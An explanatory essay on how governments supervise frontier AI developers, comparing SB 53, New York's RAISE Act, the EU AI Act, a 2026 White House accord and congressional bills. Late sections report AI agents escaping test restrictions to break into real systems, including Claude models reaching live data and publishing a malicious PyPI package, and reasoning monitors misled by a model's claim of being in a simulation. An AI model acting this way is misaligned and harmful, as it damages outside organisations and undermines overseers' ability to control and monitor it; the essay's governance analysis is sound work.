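# Corporate governance of AI developers under government supervision

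## What supervision is and why it reaches inside a company

Corporate governance covers who in a company may decide what, who reviews the people deciding, and what records they leave. At AI companies, founders, investors and staff settled these matters for years, but governments are now involved too. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, the European Union regulates them under its AI Act, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models using computing power above a legal threshold. A frontier developer counts as "large" if its revenue also passes a set figure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples.

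Officials cannot tell from the finished model alone whether such a company handles its risks well. They have to learn how the company tests the model, who sees the results and who can hold back a release. Supervision, a form of regulation that comes from banking, lets them find this out. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it by two elements. The first is the power to gather non-public information outside a formal investigation: supervisors read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for more data when something puzzles them. The second is discretion over how to respond. Supervisors may offer informal guidance, require a change of practice, delay a product launch or begin enforcement.

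Access to information and discretion depend on each other. Officials who may ask a company for anything already use discretion when they choose what to ask for. If they could learn everything but do nothing about it, they would have little leverage, because the company would lose nothing by answering slowly. Discretion also lets officials reward candour. As Wills points out, a company that shares information and responds to concerns can hope for lighter oversight.

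### Disclosure, fixed rules and liability

Most AI law so far relies on tools other than supervision. The simplest is disclosure, which requires a company to publish certain information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a choice of transparency over control or restrictions on capability. Disclosure is cheap and leaves companies free to experiment, but readers see only what the company wrote and have no right to ask follow-up questions. Some of the most useful evidence, such as the details of a security weakness, is also unfit to publish.

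Fixed rules go further and tell companies what to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it permits and a camera can enforce it. The instruction is a principle, which somebody has to apply case by case. Rules give certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" means little until someone with access to the facts judges whether a company has met it, so this approach needs something close to supervision.

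Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice. It depends heavily on one of them, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Another is that regulators have limited expertise. Both can be true, since checking an argument often takes less knowledge than constructing one. But the difference may be small, and an official who knows too little to specify a good test may also fail to notice a bad one. They accept that if their assumptions fail, relying more on rules might be better.

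Liability lets people sue after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have spelled out a duty of reasonable care and let the state's attorney general seek damages for harms such as mass casualties. Several later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wills objects that lawsuits deal poorly with risks to society at large, such as the use of a model to develop weapons. Courts cannot restore what such an event destroys, and the damages could exceed what any company could pay.

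*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models. The certifiers would still look inside the company. But joining would be voluntary, and certifiers that depend on developers for business have a motive to be lenient, so the scheme's rigour depends a good deal on how firmly the government oversees them.

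### Wills's conditions and the case for AI

Wills does not treat supervision as a default, because it gives officials real power, sometimes with limited accountability. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets three conditions for using it: no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

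His argument that supervision is necessary starts from uncertainty. The technology changes fast enough to make rigid rules outdated, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Strict rules written now might burden companies needlessly, but waiting for proof might mean acting only after the harm has occurred. Supervisors can monitor developers, build expertise and tighten their demands if the evidence worsens. They can also learn things a company has not yet made public, such as a jump in capability or how it uses its own AI tools.

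The second condition requires weighing the benefits of supervision against its drawbacks, and Wills acknowledges several. Supervisors may act arbitrarily or defer to an industry that pays far better than the state does. Companies may not know how to comply, zealous officials may block useful products, and an agency holding developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. He thinks careful design can contain these problems and that none of them is reason enough to reject supervision.

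He argues that supervision is feasible because governments already supervise aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where companies also know more than the government. In AI, a legislature would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and requesting further detail. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

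The first condition, that no other form of regulation will do, is the hardest to establish. The American state laws rely on the possibility that disclosure is enough for now. The third condition depends on whether agencies can hire people who understand the work. Wills makes a more persuasive case for giving officials information than for giving them discretion, because a reader who doubts that officials should ever hold back a model can still accept that they ought to know what it can do.

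### Continuous and dedicated supervision

Wills's definition doesn't specify how often officials examine a company or how many officials are assigned to it. Supervision is continuous when officials receive information throughout the year, not only at scheduled inspections or product launches. Large American banks send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors also hold regular meetings, make spot checks and occasionally examine a single subject in depth.

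Supervision is dedicated when the same staff work on a particular company and come to know its systems, habits and people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Dedicated staff can work on or off the company's premises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, where the processes that matter are physical, while British bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices.

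The argument for supervising AI developers continuously is that danger may arise well before a model's release. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the launch of new models, but they train and use those models internally first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A continuous supervisor might also have missed its significance, but it could have asked about the traffic in May, whereas an official who examined only new products would have had no reason to.

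Supervision of this kind is expensive, and a government can afford it only for a small number of companies whose failures would do great damage. Frontier AI developers fit this description for now. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms producing such systems at five to ten.

### Why supervisors need a process to inspect

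Twenty officials cannot redo the work of a company with thousands of employees. Supervisors therefore mostly judge how a firm manages risk and leave the managing to the firm. The Federal Reserve, for example, checks whether a bank has sound ways of identifying and controlling its risks. Its examiners examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's summaries are misleading. A supervisor of AI developers would probably also start with how the company decides that a model is safe enough, and would repeat a safety test only if the result looked surprising.

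Outside supervision shapes how a company works internally because an outsider can inspect a process only if the company has one, has written it down, has put a named person in charge of each step and keeps records as it goes. Suppose a developer's policy is that no model goes on sale until staff have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A supervisor will ask who ran the test, what they found, who received the result, whether anyone objected and who approved the release. If the company made the decision in unrecorded conversations, it may have decided well, but it cannot show this. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before acting on each consequential decision, developers record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether the company could still undo it, and later add a note of what happened. They add that a record only makes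 people answerable, and that accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

Companies in other industries have long had roles for this kind of work. The board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, oversees a company and appoints its chief executive. An officer is a senior executive, such as the chief executive or the chief financial officer, who runs some or all of the company under the board's authority. An independent director sits on the board but has no management job and no disqualifying ties to the company, such as a large contract with it.

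An internal control is a procedure or technical check meant to keep the company in line with its policies and the law. One example is software that blocks a model's release until two named people have approved it. Internal audit is a team inside the company that tests whether such controls work. It reports to the board so that the managers whose work it examines cannot easily bury its findings.

The three lines model divides the labour among these people. Operating teams manage the risks their own work creates, a separate risk or compliance function oversees them, and internal audit checks both. In the biological-weapons example, the team building the model would arrange the test and fix any problems it revealed. A risk officer outside that team would decide whether the test was demanding enough and could challenge the result. Internal auditors would later check a sample of releases to confirm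 that the tests and challenges took place. A supervisor can question all three groups and compare their answers.

Judging a company's process is an imperfect check, because a company can follow a tidy procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion. Bank and nuclear supervisors can check a firm's procedures against widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core. There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. This leads supervisors to rely on process even more, and makes it harder for them to tell whether the process works.

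### Regulating the company or the model

A law could avoid much of this by defining dangerous models and setting requirements for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against making that the main approach. Legislators usually identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, however, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to produce synthetic training data or a training run that failed and had to restart.

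They argue more fundamentally that some of the risk does not lie in any model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Two models that are fairly harmless alone may be dangerous in combination, for instance if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other holds data on biological threats. Rules about the properties of single models do not cover any of these cases.

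Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies that meet a trigger, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Financial regulation often works this way, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. They also discuss hybrids, in which a company comes under the law by training a large enough model, and its duties cover its activities as a whole. The American definition of a large frontier developer is a similar hybrid, combining computing power with revenue.

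A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and that an attempt would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, supervising a handful of rich companies would leave most of that danger untouched. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for the systems left outside, but reply that the most advanced developers would still create risks of their own that need watching. That seems right, and it is a reason to look inside the leading companies, but entity-based regulation offers little protection from anyone else.

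Governments can demand more or less of the companies they supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure duties, through requirements such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection used in nuclear power. Current AI regimes are towards the light end. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the three state laws as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these amounts to a general power to question staff and order changes. The EU comes closer because its AI Office can request information, evaluate models and demand corrections, but the office often depends on developers to alert it to problems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the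 reporting duty is uncertain. The White House accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that statute made it binding only later.

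## What governments now require of AI developers

The laws on frontier AI require developers to write certain documents, publish some and send others to officials. The laws differ most in what officials can do afterwards. California and New York use nearly the same wording for many duties, but New York is also creating an office, funded by developers, that can write further rules. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The White House accord covers matters that California and New York leave largely to the companies, such as outside audits and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court.

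### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but most other duties apply only to large ones.

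A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Anyone can read these documents. Every three months, each large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, not released to the public, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. This is the part of SB 53 closest to supervision, because it gives officials regular information about models that may never go on sale.

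SB 53 gives the office only a narrow view of the risk from internal use. A developer may replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one if it informs the office in writing. It sends only a summary of "any" assessment, so the office does not see the underlying test results, and a developer that assessed nothing during the quarter has nothing to send. The developer's framework must cover how it assesses risk from internal use, but SB 53 does not set how often it must do so.

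The computing threshold creates another gap. A company that has crossed it once is a frontier developer, but its duties concern the models that crossed it. If it later builds a smaller model that is just as capable, as o1-mini was in mathematics and coding, the company does not have to publish a transparency report for that model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

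The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. Penalizing the last of these turns a company's promises into legal duties, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely.

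Illinois has since passed a law on the same model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, which in practice should include any model on general sale. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

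The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes harm from information already public in much the same form.

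A framework under the act must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the measures a company takes when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the use of third parties to assess risk. It must also cover the internal governance practices that ensure all this happens, and the possibility that a model used internally will get around its overseers. California's SB 53 has a similar list, but it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that had given little thought to the security of its weights could more easily satisfy the Californian wording.

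Neither state prescribes the answers. A developer can set its danger threshold high, use outside evaluators sparingly and let a junior committee make the final decision on releases, as long as it describes these arrangements and follows them. The governance item leaves developers especially wide discretion. It requires a company to have some internal practices and to describe them, but not to appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit team or involve the board.

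The quarterly summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's approval, whereas in California the developer only has to give notice. The difference is small, but it gives officials a chance to discuss what they need and when.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, and again whenever the information materially changes. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three contacts for government inquiries. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This system resembles a register more than a licence, because the act doesn't require a company to pass a safety test before filing and states no ground for rejecting one whose safety practices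 look weak.

The office could do the most through its power to make rules. The New York State Legislature authorised it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For example, developers could be required to provide follow-up information after an incident or send their frameworks directly to the office. SB 53 gives California's office no power this broad. New York could therefore move somewhat closer to supervision without a new statute, although the act does not expressly let the office interview staff, inspect premises or test models.

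### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. Revenue does not matter, so a small company with one very large model is in the same category as Google.

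The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

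These duties are broad principles, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. By the time it places a model on the market, the company also gives the office a report on the model's risks, the tests behind its conclusions and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. It reassesses the framework at least once a year and, with some exceptions, updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

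Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Meta and other companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act and show by other adequate means that they do. The Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Such requests rest on powers that the American offices lack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and may begin with an informal discussion. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when this information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent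 experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

Under the two articles, officials read documents first, ask for more if the answers seem inadequate, and then test the model. Bank examiners similarly move from a bank's summaries to its underlying data. But European officials must be able to connect their requests to compliance or a systemic risk, and they do not routinely sit in on a developer's meetings. A limited interface to a model may also reveal less than the company's internal tests.

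### Reporting, costs and penalties compared

The following table lists the regular duties in California, New York and the EU. It leaves out incident reports, which all three also require.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
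| What officials receive | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same summaries, and a disclosure statement | Notice of each qualifying model; under the code, the safety framework and a report on each model; other documents on request |
| How often | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts; statement every two years and after material changes | Notice within two weeks; under the code, a report by the time of release and, for the most capable models, updates at least every six months |
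| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large frontier developers, in pro rata shares | The EU |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

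Only New York charges developers for the cost of supervising them. Its Department of Financial Services will divide the direct and indirect costs of administering the law among the large frontier developers, much as it already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. This should help the office hire staff who understand the technology without competing for general tax revenue. It could also make the office wary of the few companies that fund it, since each has a reason to contest its spending. However, those companies cannot choose a different regulator, as they could choose a different certifier under Ball's proposal for private certifiers. The act does not specify how to calculate each company's share. If the department divided the costs equally, a company with revenue just above $500 million would pay as much as Google, whereas shares based on revenue would put most of the cost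 on the largest companies.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer whose disclosure statement was missing for a full year would owe $365,000, on top of the assessments it owed and anything the attorney general won in court. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation. The Commission can impose such a fine on a company that ignores a request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

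Repeated violations could raise the American totals, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would embarrass a company whose customers include banks and hospitals. Still, a developer would risk far more money by withholding an unflattering document from the European Union than from California or New York. In both states, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the section on civil penalties does not cover its failure to do so. New York's daily penalty also has a drafting problem, because it applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the act defines large developers and not large models.

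### "Trust but verify"

Carnegie's Singer and his co-authors see SB 53 as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Wills bases the argument for supervision on the same choice. SB 53 is meant to generate the missing evidence. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The name for this approach, "trust but verify," comes from the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

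They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must also strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They argue that the law's influence on other states makes California's early choices more important. Officials have to decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports deserve attention first.

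The first of these recommendations points to the main weakness of SB 53, which relies heavily on trust and provides little verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no express power to demand the full assessment or run its own test if a summary looks too reassuring. Verification then depends on whistleblowers, outside researchers who can test a model only after its release, or an investigation by the attorney general. New York's office may narrow this gap by making rules. Europe's AI Act is closer to what Singer's group describes, because an official who doubts a company's account can insist on seeing more.

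The report's contributors know the subject well, and some have since taken jobs in government or at AI developers. Michael Chen now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group and whose proposals for private certification and entity-based regulation were discussed earlier, is at OpenAI. These moves do not undermine the argument, and people who have worked on both sides may be the best placed to make such a law succeed. But the moves show how few experts there are, and a verifier that recruits from the same small group as the companies may find it difficult to stay independent of them.

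AEI's John Bailey, like the Carnegie group, treats the three state laws as closely related. Their similarity helps companies, because one framework can largely serve several states, but it also means that the laws share weaknesses. For example, California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, so if that threshold is wrong, it is wrong in both states.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed a short document on AI safety at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later announcements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

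Journalists have used two names for what is almost certainly one document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* give the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both sets of reports describe the same date, signatories and four layers of controls, and both trace the text to Trump's Truth Social account.

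Its central commitment is that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
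3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking followed incidents at the companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

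The accord is more specific about a company's internal structure than the laws of California and New York are. New York requires a developer to describe its governance practices and its use of third parties, while the accord calls for an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditor's reports. The signatories did not commit to sending those reports to the government, so a company could carry out all four layers without giving officials any new information.

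The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Under the accord's text, the measures could later become laws or regulations. Amodei, from the signatories' side, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

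Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord contains no penalty for a company that signs and does nothing, and in September it also contained no deadline for signatories to act.

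The dates for the companies' commitments came on 3 December, after they met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments in the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

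These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has named an auditor. They are less helpful for judging the quality of the work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must also name the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without agreed standards to audit against, although starting early could let them comment on the standards while the company is writing them.

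The wording also changed. In September the companies promised an internal team that would check whether the controls worked. The December statement refers to a team that monitors model safety, which could just mean people who watch the models. In terms of the three lines model, a company might meet the December deadline with a team that operates controls and still have nobody who tests them. The September version is more demanding, whether the change was deliberate or just loose drafting.

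State law may indirectly give parts of the accord some legal force. If a large developer writes the four layers into its frontier AI framework, the attorneys general of California and, from January, New York can seek penalties if the developer fails to follow them. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one might be held liable for the announcement, even though the accord is not binding. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer to keep the four layers out of the framework.

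### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind these deadlines. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Trump's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, soon after the accord's second deadline. *Trump's AI task force starts work and tells labs to report rogue behaviour* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael, an undersecretary of defence,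 is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

The task force's leaders have spoken like supervisors, warning companies shortly before the first meeting that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the president created the task force, and Congress has given it no power of its own to compel documents or to inspect or fine developers. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. If a company sends a late or evasive report, the task force can complain, publicise the matter or turn to an agency that has legal powers over part of the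 problem.

An invitation from the director of national intelligence is hard for an AI developer to decline, even when no law requires it to accept, because the federal government buys AI services, controls exports of advanced chips and can create problems for a company in many other ways. Such pressure can work faster than a statute, but it is less predictable. A developer has no written standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and a new president could abandon the arrangement on the first day in office.

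### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet replaced the task force with a permanent body, but it now has several proposals to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California and New York could remain in force alongside a federal regime.

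The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This proposal is the closest to the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and it would give officials direct knowledge that they cannot get from quarterly summaries. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

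None of these proposals is law. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. Trahan says she is still talking to him about the revised version, but he has not formally joined it, so only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have more control over the agenda in the new Congress, but they would still need the signature of a president who has told the companies to police themselves, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

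## How information travels from staff to the regulator

A report to a government office usually begins with something odd in a log. An engineer or monitoring software has to notice it, someone has to judge that it matters, and a lawyer has to decide whether it meets a legal definition before anyone writes to an official. Information can be delayed or lost at each handover. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. The laws restrict that choice only for events that meet their definitions, so officials depend heavily on what staff notice and pass on.

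### Detection and first triage

Anthropic's test incidents of 2026 are the best-documented case of a developer finding such events. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching records of its own tests for similar incidents two days later. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

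Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began. By the next day they had looked through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In the most serious one, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python software from, and 15 real systems ran it. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one it could not reach. On 30 July it published its account, which does not describe any report to a regulator.

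Anthropic published its findings a week after it started searching. But the earliest of these intrusions dated from April, and neither Anthropic, Irregular nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The first search also missed some records. In August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar severity.

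The team that runs the test should be responsible for detection, because it knows what normal activity looks like and can stop the run. Detection fails when nobody reads the logs until weeks later, or when each company assumes that its partner has checked the network. Automated monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning missed the PyPI case because the model's argument that it was in a simulation misled them too. Live monitors that block dangerous actions caught such behaviour reliably. A developer therefore needs at least one check that does not rely on the model's explanation of its actions.

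Outsiders also detect incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests on 4 August. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers. A developer should give outsiders a contact that reaches its incident staff at any hour, because a warning sent to a general support address could sit unread for days.

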